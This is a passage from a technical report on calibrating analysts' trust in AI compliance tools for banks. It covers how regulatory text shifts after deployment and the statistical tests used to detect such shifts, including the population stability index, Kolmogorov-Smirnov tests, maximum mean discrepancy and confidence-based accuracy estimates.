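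An overall accuracy figure can correct an analyst's general level of trust, but it doesn't help them decide which outputs to doubt. A digest could help with that if it broke the results down by type of text, for example by number of cross-references. Guo and colleagues don't say whether theirs did.

Seeded-error exercises have a better chance of improving analysts' ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, because they provide practice that ordinary work rarely does. In the weekly sessions, analysts reviewed outputs that contained deliberate mistakes. Guo and colleagues attribute the fall in unchecked acceptance to the sessions and the confidence scores, but they don't define unchecked acceptance. The sessions may also have improved everyday work less than performance during the exercises, when analysts presumably knew they were looking for mistakes.

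A bank could learn more at little extra cost by introducing the measures to different teams at different times. The analysts in the parallel run worked in three teams. One team could have started with digests, another with seeded errors and the third with neither, before all three received both. If the bank also hid a few errors in each team's ordinary work, it could compare how many each team caught and how many correct outputs each rejected. With four analysts in each team, the bank could detect only large effects, but this would still be better evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

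### Experiments that compare interventions

Bo and colleagues tested three interventions on advice from GPT-4o against a control group, with about 100 people in each group. One group saw a reminder to verify at the end of every answer, another saw highlights on the words that the model had been less certain of, and the third saw the reasoning without the conclusion. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and the sensitivity and bias calculated from those rates.

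| Intervention | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when it was wrong | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | +0.13 |
| Conclusion left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | +0.07 |

People accepted more good advice and less bad advice only with the reminder. Highlighting mainly made them more reluctant to accept either kind. Leaving out the conclusion also reduced reliance overall, but it may have helped people tell good advice from bad somewhat better. Each estimate of this ability, called sensitivity, has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so the differences are uncertain.

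The reminder's success may also be due to chance. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of the appropriate reliance ratio across the two tasks, and only this one was statistically significant (p = 0.04). In the second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, the reminder barely changed sensitivity (0.57 compared with 0.56, if reliance means moving at least halfway towards the AI's estimate).

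The two larger studies by Cohen and colleagues also found that results depend on the task. In one, 100 people in five groups of 20 attempted ten visual puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them. People without AI help got 24.6% right, while those who saw the AI's answers got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding explanations, heat maps or probabilities to the AI's answers made no significant difference.

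In the other, 80 people in four groups of 20 answered ten LSAT questions, and the AI was again right on six.

| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
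| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here, people who saw the AI's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were also the only group to do better than the 60% they would have scored by accepting every answer. Showing probabilities made people more sceptical of right and wrong answers alike, without improving accuracy. Cohen and colleagues print the same test statistic for accuracy and for correcting errors, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. The advantage in accuracy is large enough that this hardly matters for that result, but the evidence on correcting errors is weaker.

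The results probably differed between the tasks because people can check a written argument against the text of an LSAT question, whereas a written account of a visual pattern is harder to verify. Compliance review also involves checking arguments against text, so explanations may help there too. However, people have plenty of reason to read explanations critically when the AI is wrong four times in ten. Analysts who see an error once every nine days may just skim them. Even in the best group, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

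A bank might benefit more from using confidence scores to select outputs for forced review than from displaying them beside every finding. In the puzzle study, Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well above the second, and had otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the same probabilities and decided for themselves. The calculation reused the study's responses, so the gain may be smaller on new cases.

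In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that tries to detect misplaced trust as it happens and respond to it. Fifteen people used it, five each in hiring, financial and legal scenarios, over 144 recorded steps. The software estimated each person's trust, mostly from whether they accepted the chatbot's answers, and subtracted an estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness. It counted a difference above a small threshold as over-trust. The trustworthiness estimate depended on a hidden observer, who recorded when the chatbot's answers contained flaws or corrections.

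When people trusted the chatbot too much, correcting its answer narrowed the gap between their trust and the chatbot's score in all six cases. Part of this effect was built into the measure, because recording a correction automatically raised the score. People's trust rose in three of the six cases. Additional explanations narrowed the gap in only one of four cases and raised trust in three, even though these people already trusted the chatbot too much. With so few cases and no control group, these results are suggestive at best.

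The chatbot also displayed a fixed warning to check its output whenever it detected over-trust. When this warning appeared alone, people's estimated trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases. This result seems to conflict with the reminder's success on the LSAT questions, but participants in that experiment answered only four questions each, while Ding and colleagues recorded almost ten steps per person. Compliance analysts would see the same warning thousands of times, and Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore it.

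## How regulatory text changes after a system is deployed

A compliance system can become less accurate without anyone altering it, because regulators keep changing the text it processes. Analysts who learned from its earlier performance how far to rely on it may then trust it too much. How easily a firm can notice the problem depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* be an input, such as a duty paired with a policy clause, and *y* the correct answer: compliant, partial gap or full gap. P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each answer is correct, and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is for a given input. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of distribution shift:

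- **Covariate shift**: P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. The system receives different inputs, but the correct answer for any given input is the same as before.
- **Label shift**: P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. The mix of correct answers changes, but gaps and compliant cases each look the way they always did.
- **Concept shift**: P(y | x) changes. The same input now has a different correct answer.

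A new drafting style causes covariate shift. During the parallel run, for example, one Basel III amendment nested conditions inside each other across several articles. An expert could still read it correctly, but such nesting was rare in ComplianceNLP's training data.

A wave of amendments that opens many gaps at once causes label shift. In the earlier example of 1,000 duties with 100 real gaps, the lower threshold caught 90 gaps and produced 30 false alerts. Suppose amendments raise the number of gaps to 300 and the system recognizes both gaps and non-gaps as well as before. It will catch 270 gaps and produce about 23 false alerts. Precision rises from 75% to 92%, but missed gaps triple from 10 to 30. Confidence scores also become misleading, since a score that used to correspond to a 50% chance of a gap now corresponds to a 79% chance. Amendments usually bring new wording as well, so label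 shift and covariate shift often occur together.

Concept shift is the hardest to notice. Suppose a rule tells banks to report every "large exposure", another article defines that as 10% of capital, and a bank's policy uses the same figure. If the regulator lowers the definition to 5%, the policy now has a gap, although the text of the reporting rule and the policy hasn't changed. A system that compares only those two texts will compute the same similarity and confidence scores as before. Monitoring the rule's wording won't detect the change either. The bank needs new labels, and even those will be wrong if the analysts don't read the definition.

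If the system also reads the definition, a change to the definition is visible in its input. But the relevant text may be hard to find. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), which tests language models on changing law, includes correction notices that alter a definition or threshold, later laws that implicitly replace earlier ones, and extensions that keep an expiring rule in force.

Even when the wording changes, the size of the edit is a poor guide to its importance. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) gave 13 openly available models old Thai court cases with the statutes the court had applied, using either the text in force at the time or today's text. In one case, an amendment to the Bankruptcy Act had replaced "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115", which removed a protection for buyers. In another, a rewritten divorce rule referred to "each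 spouse" instead of the man and the woman, but property was still divided equally.

Using today's text lowered scores by 0.45 points out of 10 in the 428 cases where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, but made no difference in the 331 cases where only the wording had changed. Larger edits tended to lower scores more, but the correlation was only 0.35, and rule changes with smaller-than-average edits still lowered scores by 0.21 points. The models still cited the right sections, so checking section numbers would have revealed almost nothing.

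Concept shift also makes old labels wrong. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that 2.3% of the citations in the main part of their earlier test set were out of date after two years. *LLM-based IR-system for Bank Supervisors* (2025), which describes a search tool, reports that rule changes make it difficult to find comparable past findings. A bank that uses old analyst decisions to test or retrain its system has to check whether those decisions are still correct.

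### Following a chain of amendments

The critical liquidity gap that Guo and colleagues describe arose from a chain of amendments. It concerns the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive a month of financial stress.

In their account, an earlier Basel text, d295, set out which assets count toward the ratio. A later one, d424, revised the conditions for counting reserves held at a central bank and gave national supervisors a say in when banks may draw on them. Article 412 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation puts the ratio into EU law. The bank's policy 12.2 still followed the earlier criteria, so it presumably went from compliant to a full gap when the later text changed them.

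A search by meaning and shared words would not have found the whole chain. It ranked the relevant passage of the earlier text seventh, but the system keeps only the top five results, and it did not return the EU article. The knowledge graph supplied both. But when experts listed every cross-reference in 150 provisions, the graph contained only about 87% of them. If links go missing independently, a chain of two links is complete about 76% of the time and a chain of three about 67%. Most of the missing links were references without an explicit citation, such as "the provisions governing capital requirements".

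The document numbers in this example appear to be wrong. The Basel Committee's d295 is its standard on stable funding, and d424 is its 2017 package of final reforms. The structure of the chain is still realistic, because a Basel standard binds banks only once a jurisdiction puts it into law.

A system has to track when each regulatory text applies, as well as which one is newest. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests AI assistants on banking conduct rules, including the 14-day right to withdraw from a consumer credit agreement. This right moved from Article 14 of a 2008 EU directive to Article 26 of a 2023 directive, which applies from 20 November 2026. For about three years, a system that always preferred the newest text would have cited a provision that did not yet apply.

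### Changes that are not in the law

Accuracy can also change when regulators alter how they publish documents, even if the law stays the same. Guo and colleagues use separate software to read files from the SEC, the EU and the Basel Committee, and had to update it when the SEC introduced a new format for cross-references. Software that doesn't recognize a reference may leave it out, so later steps receive a duty that looks simpler than it is.

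Each duty-policy pair includes one of the firm's policies, so a bank that rewrites its policies changes the system's inputs even if every regulation stays the same. Altered policies lowered accuracy in laboratory tests. A new business line or jurisdiction brings unfamiliar duties. About a fifth of the missed gaps that Guo and colleagues examined existed only under a particular country's version of a rule. Their graph also leaves out neighbouring frameworks such as EMIR, the EU's rules on derivatives, so a bank that expanded into derivatives would encounter references to provisions the system doesn't contain.

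The supplier of a language model may also change it without notice. This differs from a distribution shift because the inputs and correct answers stay the same, but the firm sees the same symptom, a change in accuracy. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on rules with nested exceptions in March 2026 and again in April. GPT-5.4's accuracy on 58 insurance scenarios rose from 96.6% to 100%, although the model name and prompt were the same.

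That difference is only two answers, but their results for Claude Opus 4.6 are harder to attribute to chance. In March the model got seven of 68 scenarios about a fictional spacecraft law wrong, and it failed the same seven in each of ten further attempts. By April its error rate on the set had dropped from 10% to 1.5%. Simpson and colleagues sell a rule engine as an alternative to language models, so they have an interest in showing that the models are unstable. Both changes were improvements, but a model could also get worse in the same way. A bank avoids this risk if it runs its own copy of a model, as ComplianceNLP does with Llama 3.

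### How much accuracy models lose over time

Researchers usually measure the effect of time by training a model on older documents and testing it on newer ones. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and Androutsopoulos (2021) did this in *MultiEURLEX* with 65,000 EU laws and a model that assigned topics from a list of 7,390. When they divided the laws at random, the model scored 74.0 out of 100 on laws it had not seen. When they trained it on laws from 1958 to 2010, it scored 58.7 on laws from 2010 to 2012 and 48.4 on laws from 2012 to 2016. They call this concept drift, but their evidence is of changes in the mix of topics and in phrasing, which this report calls label shift and covariate shift.

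In *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2022) repeated the comparison with fewer topics and added UK laws and biomedical articles. For the laws, they used a small version of LEGAL-BERT, the type of model ComplianceNLP uses to extract duties. The table shows F1 scores.

| Documents | Broad topics, random split | Broad topics, split by date | Narrower topics, random split | Narrower topics, split by date |
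|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU laws | 86.8 | 79.3 | 77.6 | 68.4 |
| UK laws | 89.3 | 80.4 | 78.2 | 69.2 |
| Biomedical articles | 86.5 | 86.0 | 71.9 | 68.6 |

The legal models lost between seven and nine points, and the biomedical ones lost at most about three. *EUROPA* (2024) found a larger difference, 14.1 points, for a model that generates key phrases for legal documents. These tasks are simpler than finding compliance gaps. *ChronosLex* (2024) notes that assigning topics to laws is much shallower than the analysis judges do, so the shifts may differ too.

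Comparing random and dated splits can also exaggerate the effect of time, because the newer documents may simply be harder. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing each model with one trained on text from the test year. On general web text, the older model's disadvantage grew steadily with the years between training and testing.

*Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) allows the same comparison. Ovcharov trained four models to predict whether Ukrainian courts would grant, partly grant or dismiss a claim. The data comprised 428,000 decisions from before the war (2008–2013), after the annexation of Crimea (2014–2021) and during the full-scale invasion (2022–2026). Scores are F1, averaged across the three outcomes.

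| Model | Trained and tested on 2008–2013 | Trained on 2008–2013, tested on 2022–2026 | Trained and tested on 2022–2026 | Disadvantage of old training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Base | 67.2 | 46.9 | 60.3 | 13.4 |
| XLM-R Large | 68.2 | 41.0 | 59.1 | 18.1 |
| Legal-XLM-R Base | 49.1 | 37.9 | 56.3 | 18.4 |
| Legal-XLM-R Large | 54.2 | 42.0 | 56.2 | 14.2 |

Ovcharov reports that the models lost between 11.2 and 27.2 points between the first period and the last. In the last column, all four were 13 to 18 points worse than the same model trained on recent decisions, which suggests that legal pretraining gave little protection. Ovcharov also reports that the models pretrained on legal text lost less, but this seems to be because they had done poorly on the early decisions too.

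War changes a legal system far more than a typical year of financial regulation does, so a bank should not expect drops in score this large. The scores are also somewhat uncertain because two of Ovcharov's tables differ by up to three points for the same tests. XLM-R models trained on the latest decisions did at least as well on pre-war cases as models trained on those cases. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) suggests that this is because courts still apply old statutes alongside new ones, so recent decisions contain both.

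Researchers have set up similar tests for financial text. *Predict the Future from the Past?* (2023) proposes testing market sentiment classifiers only on text written after their training data. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) trains models on US companies' annual reports one fiscal year at a time, from 2015 to 2020, and scores them separately on earlier and later years. Both papers concern whether a text is positive or negative, so the legal studies are closer to compliance work.

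### What retrieving the current text solves

A language model's training data covers the law only up to a cutoff date. Retrieval addresses this by giving the model the current text along with the question. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests how much this helps, using 115 questions about German provisions that changed after two models' training ended.

| Source of the law | Right outcome | Fully correct reasoning |
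|---|---|---|
| Model's memory | 24% and 40% | 0% |
| Web search | 47% and 63% | 3% and 17% |
| Retrieval limited to versions valid on the date in question | 83% to 87% | 46% to 51% |

Many of the questions had yes-or-no answers, which guessing would get right about half the time. The models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, are no longer current, but newer models also have training cutoffs. Retrieval removed most of the wrong outcomes, but about half the answers still contained a reasoning error.

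The collection of texts has to record when each version applied. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, point out that successive versions of an article are often almost identical, so a search by meaning can hardly distinguish them. Article 219 of the French tax code, for example, set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019 and 25% from 2022. On 209 questions about past tax law, models that searched only the current code answered 2.7% correctly, while models that searched dated versions answered 98.3% correctly. The gap is this wide partly because Cymbler and colleagues chose questions the current code could not answer. A bank would face such questions mainly when it reviews past conduct.

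Even when regulatory texts are dated, a model may apply the wrong version. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, gave nine models Chinese civil cases decided after a new Civil Code took effect in 2021. All nine scored above 70% when the new code applied and below 25% when the older law did. Yet they did well on separate questions about which law a provision came from and when each law applies. A hint to consider when each law applies raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 13% to about 50%, but Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 20%. In compliance, the same preference for newer law could lead a system to report compliance gaps under a rule not yet in force.

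Records of which text replaced which are often incomplete, and an incomplete record can do more harm than none. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to check answers that cited outdated internet standards. The models always saw summaries of the old and new documents. In some tests they also saw a record that wrongly listed the old document as still in force, because the link to its replacement was missing.

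| Model | Outdated citations caught without the record (of 24) | Caught with the incomplete record (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Describing the record as an unverified note restored most of the lost detections for every model except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms about documents that were still valid. ComplianceNLP's graph lacks about one in eight cross-references, so it could mislead a checking model in the same way, although technical standards are simpler than financial rules.

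Sometimes no single document contains the current text, because the amending law only lists changes to the old one. Shah and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models merged such changes into the original exactly right 50% of the time for single amendments and 21% of the time for chains of amendments.

The strongest models also now have more trouble applying the right text than finding it. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues let 33 models search the Thai law in force at the time of each case, the five best came within 0.4 points of the scores they reached when given the right sections. The highest score was only 7.78 out of 10.

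Retrieval also doesn't help components trained on older text, such as LEGAL-BERT, which may misread a new drafting style until the builders retrain it. New provisions also start at a disadvantage, because the system leaves them out of the graph-based reordering until it has validated their links. In testing, removing the reordering lowered F1 for gap detection by 4.6 points. Guo and colleagues report an 18-hour delay before a new provision enters the graph, but call this the median in one place and the maximum in another.

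## Statistical tests for detecting a shift without labels

A bank that waits for correct answers may learn of a distribution shift months after it began, and it may never get answers for compliance gaps the system missed. Shift tests avoid the wait by comparing the documents from two periods, or the system's outputs for them. They can detect a change, but most can't show whether the system has become less accurate.

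### Choosing two windows and turning text into numbers

The tests compare a reference window with a recent window. A fixed reference, such as the documents the builders used to test the system, makes gradual change visible because the difference builds up. It also keeps triggering alarms after the bank has dealt with the change, until someone resets it. A sliding reference, such as the previous month, needs no resetting but can hide gradual change. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, used a sliding reference for artificial data streams and a fixed one for a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, the Turkish online retailer where most of them work.

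A longer recent window makes small shifts easier to detect but delays the alarm. The parallel run averaged about 560 updates a week, so a weekly window would be large enough for most of the tests below.

The tests also need numbers instead of text. A bank can count categories, such as the share of updates from each framework or the share of duties with three or more cross-references. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating toxic comments, compares the frequencies of short word sequences. A bank can also use embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Or it can use the system's outputs, such as labels and confidence scores.

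*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the same test may give different results on different representations of the same data. For example, if a Basel III document nested conditions in a new way, its topic might hardly change, so embeddings that mainly reflect topic could stay the same while confidence scores fell.

Outputs also change if a vendor replaces its model without notice, a risk that *MOSS* (2026) raises for search and recommendation systems too. A bank can check for this by rescoring the same set of old documents every week, since a change in their scores means the software has changed.

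### The population stability index

Banks already use one shift measure widely in credit scoring, the population stability index (PSI). It compares the shares of cases in each category:

PSI = sum over categories of (recent share − reference share) × ln(recent share / reference share).

The reference shares below show how the 423 duty-policy pairs in ComplianceNLP's test set divide among the three frameworks. The recent shares are invented. The last column shows how often the cited provisions supported the system's outputs in a separate test by Guo and colleagues.

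| Framework | Reference share | Recent share | Contribution to PSI | Outputs supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.040 | 95.8% |
| MiFID II | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 94.1% |
| Basel III | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.082 | 92.4% |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.127 | |

By the usual rule of thumb, an index below 0.10 requires no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 should be investigated, and one above 0.25 may mean that the model needs rebuilding. The index here is about 0.13, which is in the range for investigation. But if accuracy within each framework stays the same, overall accuracy falls only from 94.4% to 93.9%, because the system handles the three frameworks almost equally well.

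Conversely, accuracy can fall substantially while the index stays at exactly zero. Suppose the shares stay at their reference values, but new Basel III documents contain so many nested conditions that accuracy on that framework drops to 79%, Guo and colleagues' estimate for duties with such conditions. Overall accuracy then falls to 91.2%, a loss almost seven times as large as in the first case.

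An index that compares each month with the one before can miss slow change. If the shares in the table moved in equal steps over eight months, that index would be about 0.002 every month, while one that compared each month with a fixed reference would reach the full 0.13 by the end.

The index is also undefined if a category had no cases in the reference window. A bank that starts receiving rules on derivatives would have to treat the first such rule as an alarm in itself.

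### Why the usual thresholds are unreliable

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the thresholds for the population stability index to a 1994 book by Lewis on credit scoring. *Statistical properties of the population stability index* (Yurdakul and Naranjo) points out that banks apply them without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss real shifts. Both rates depend on the number of recent documents, *n*. If nothing has changed, *n* times the index roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are categories. For three categories, chance alone pushes the index above 5.99 / *n* about 5% of the time. That limit is 0.30 for 20 documents, 0.10 for 60 and 0.011 for 560.

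Potgieter and colleagues simulated the effect with ten equal categories. With no shift, the index reached 0.25 in 24% of samples of 50 cases. With a real shift whose true index was 0.10, it reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 cases but in only 0.03% of samples of 500. The same shift therefore leads to different decisions in small and large samples, which is a better objection to the index than the one they raise. They describe the 0.03% figure as a failure to detect the shift, which seems a little unfair because the same rule treats an index of 0.10 as too small to require rebuilding.

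Using the chi-square limit instead solves this problem, but a bank with 560 updates a week would then get an alarm at an index of 0.011, when the mix of frameworks had barely moved. Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose that a bank first decide how far any category's share may move, and then test whether the movement exceeds that tolerance.

A tolerance is useful because a bank can translate it into a limit on harm. Potgieter and colleagues show that the change in a loan portfolio's default rate can't exceed the tolerance multiplied by the sum of the categories' default rates. The same reasoning works for error rates. ComplianceNLP's error rates for the three frameworks are 4.2%, 5.9% and 7.6%, which add up to 17.7%. If no framework's share moves by more than five percentage points and accuracy within each framework stays the same, the overall error rate can rise by at most 0.9 points.

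### Comparing scores and embeddings

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of values of a single number, such as a confidence score. For every possible value *z*, it takes the share of documents at or below *z* in each window, and its statistic is the largest difference:

D = maximum over z of |reference share at or below z − recent share at or below z|.

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, *D*, is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of scores. If 10% of last month's outputs and 25% of this month's scored 0.7 or less, *D* is at least 0.15. With 560 outputs in each window, a *D* of about 0.08 or more is significant at the 5% level.

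An embedding contains hundreds of numbers, and a bank that tested each of them at the 5% level would get many false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 384 numbers, a common embedding size, each test then has to reach a level of 0.00013, which requires a *D* of about 0.13, so small shifts are harder to detect. Separate tests also miss changes in how the numbers vary together.

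A single badly chosen feature can trigger constant false alarms. In the Trendyol data, separate KS tests flagged every window, whether or not it contained a shift, because some columns held identifiers. Publication dates and document numbers would cause the same problem in regulatory documents because they always differ between an old window and a new one, so a bank would have to remove them before testing.

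Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings at once. It starts with a similarity for each pair of documents, usually exp(−distance² / σ), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Then

MMD² = average similarity within the reference window + average similarity within the recent window − 2 × average similarity between the windows.

If the average similarity between documents were 0.62 within the first window, 0.66 within the second and 0.60 across the two, the result would be 0.62 + 0.66 − 2 × 0.60 = 0.08. To judge whether that is large, the tester shuffles the documents between the windows many times and recalculates the result each time. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles gave 0.08 or more, the p-value would be about 0.01.

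A permutation test assumes that the items it shuffles are interchangeable when nothing has changed. Passages from the same document aren't interchangeable, because they share a subject and a style. If a bank split one long Basel standard into 200 passages and shuffled them separately, the test could report a shift whenever a long document arrived. Shuffling whole documents avoids this problem.

The number of similarities to compute grows with the square of the number of documents, which is trivial for a few hundred updates but not for millions of rows. Pullu and colleagues used an approximation whose computation grows only in proportion to the data. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a test for text that needs less computation. It counts how many of each reference item's nearest neighbours also come from the reference window. With 500 documents in each window and one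 neighbour per document, the count should be about 250 if nothing has changed. A much higher count means that the old and new documents lie in different regions.

A fourth approach is to train a classifier to tell old documents from new ones. The tester trains it on half of each window and tests it on the other half. If the windows are the same size and nothing has changed, it should be right about 50% of the time. An accuracy of 56% on 500 test documents would be very unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.004). Like the other tests, this one needs care, because a classifier can reach 100% accuracy just by using the dates in the documents.

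A practical advantage of the classifier is that it ranks documents by how typical they are of the new window, so an analyst can read the top of the list to see what has changed.

### How much the tests detect

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the standard comparison of these methods. It tests them on datasets of small images altered in ten ways, such as by adding noise, rotating images or removing some examples of one class. The table shows how often each method detected the change at the 5% significance level.

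| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on an image classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on compressed images | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Chi-square test on predicted labels | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier for old and new images | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The image classifier's own probabilities worked best, and a bank already has such outputs. Reducing the probabilities to predicted labels discarded much of the information. With 1,000 images, the best method detected 84% of changes that affected every image but 54% of those that affected one in ten.

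Rabanser and colleagues left text for later work. Recent studies have begun to cover it, though in areas far from financial regulation. Zakharov and colleagues tested their method on machine-written text and on language models' false statements. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies MMD to embeddings of the questions users send to a language model, to detect attempts to copy the model. The method tests a whole window of questions together, each of which may look normal by itself.

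A whole-window test is suited to detecting a gradual change in drafting style, but not a single unusual document. One critical amendment among 560 updates makes up 0.2% of the week's text. In the Trendyol tests, the approximate MMD detected 80% of strong artificial shifts with a false alarm rate of 3%, but it couldn't reliably detect shifts that altered fewer than 0.6% of rows. A bank therefore also needs to check each document individually, for example by measuring its distance from the nearest documents in the reference window. Guo and colleagues monitored the embeddings of incoming documents during the parallel run, but they don't say which test they used, how they chose the windows or how often it gave false alarms.

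Even a correctly detected shift may not matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the standard training and test sets of a well-known collection of handwritten digits, caused partly by a difference in how the sixes slanted, but it had no worrying effect on accuracy. People are also poor judges of which shifts matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, distorted similar digits in several ways. The distortion that looked most harmless to people, a change in position and shape, reduced the model's accuracy the most.

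Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a shift harms accuracy that takes far fewer labels than checking every document. An expert labels the documents that the classifier separating old from new text considers most typical of the new window, and the tester measures the system's accuracy on them. Because these documents are the most unfamiliar, the result will usually understate accuracy on the whole window. *DriftGuard* addresses the same problem by combining a measure of overall change in wording with separate measures for the cases that matter most, including an estimate of how many toxic comments the system misses. The compliance equivalent would be to separately monitor duties that have several cross-references.

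### Working back from the system's outputs

After a label shift, a bank can estimate the new mix of correct answers without any new labels, provided the system recognizes each kind of case as well as before. It needs the system's confusion matrix, a table from earlier testing that shows how often each type of case received each label. For a system that only decides whether there is a gap, the calculation is

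share of real gaps = (share flagged − false-alert rate) / (recall − false-alert rate),

where the false-alert rate is the share of duties without a gap that the system flags.

In the invented example of 1,000 duties used earlier, the lower threshold gave a recall of 90% and a false-alert rate of 3.3%. After a wave of amendments raised the number of gaps from 100 to 300, the system flagged 293 duties. The formula estimates the share of duties with gaps as (0.293 − 0.033) / (0.900 − 0.033), or 30%, which matches the true share. With three labels, the tester solves three equations instead of one. The method fails if the system gives two kinds of case nearly the same labels, because the denominator, or its equivalent for several labels, is then close to zero.

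The greater danger is that the amendments are also harder to read. If recall on them dropped to 60%, the system would flag about 203 duties, and the formula would estimate 196 gaps instead of 300. The bank would believe it had missed about 20 gaps when it had missed 120.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a similar correction when one language model grades another's answers. In its simulations, the estimates stayed unbiased even when the graded model's accuracy differed greatly between the calibration and test data. But the simulations kept the judge's error rates constant, and in practice a shift in the text may change them.

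### Estimating accuracy from confidence scores

Other methods estimate accuracy directly. For example, a new batch of 200 outputs might contain more low scores than the 200 invented outputs used earlier to explain calibration.

| Score range | Old outputs | Share of old outputs right | New outputs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 85% | 60 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 60 | 75% | 60 | 0.85 |
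| 0.6 to 0.8 | 40 | 65% | 80 | 0.70 |

The old outputs were right 78% of the time, although their average score was 0.87. Four methods give very different estimates for the new batch.

| Method | Estimated accuracy | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82% | The scores match accuracy on the new text |
| Old accuracy minus the drop in average confidence | 73% | The scores are too high by the same amount as before |
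| Thresholded confidence | 58% | The share of scores above a fixed threshold still equals accuracy |
| Reweighting | 74% | Outputs with a given score are right as often as before |

Garg and colleagues proposed thresholded confidence in 2022. In this method, the tester finds the score that 78% of the old outputs exceed, because 78% of them were right. That score is just above 0.8. The share of new outputs above it, here about 58%, is the estimate of new accuracy. Reweighting averages the old accuracies in each range, weighted by the number of new outputs in that range. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a more general version that gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. The calculation that gave 93.9% for the changed mix of frameworks also used a form of reweighting.

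The example doesn't show which method is best, since it contains no correct answers for the new batch. But the estimates differ by up to 24 points, so a bank shouldn't rely on any of the methods without testing it. Labelling a random 100 of the new outputs would give the batch's accuracy to within about nine points and could rule out some of the estimates.

The same uncertainty applies to an episode in the parallel run, when average confidence was 0.62 on documents affected by a Basel III amendment and 0.84 overall. The second method in the table would give an estimated accuracy loss of 22 points. Guo and colleagues don't report the system's accuracy on those documents, so nobody can check the estimate.

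*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that a model's confidence may stop tracking its accuracy after a shift, and that agreement between models can increase while they are consistently wrong. When *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated confidence on some languages and tested it on others, its method had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' raw probabilities. But a variant that did well on familiar data was worse than the raw probabilities when the type of mathematics problem changed. A bank that chooses a calibration method by its results on old documents could therefore choose one that does poorly on new ones.

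None of these methods detects a rule change that leaves the system's inputs the same, such as a new definition of a large exposure in an article the system doesn't read. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes calculating how bad performance could become if such unobserved factors changed by a given amount, but the bank still has to decide how large a change is plausible.

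### Why daily checks cause false alarms

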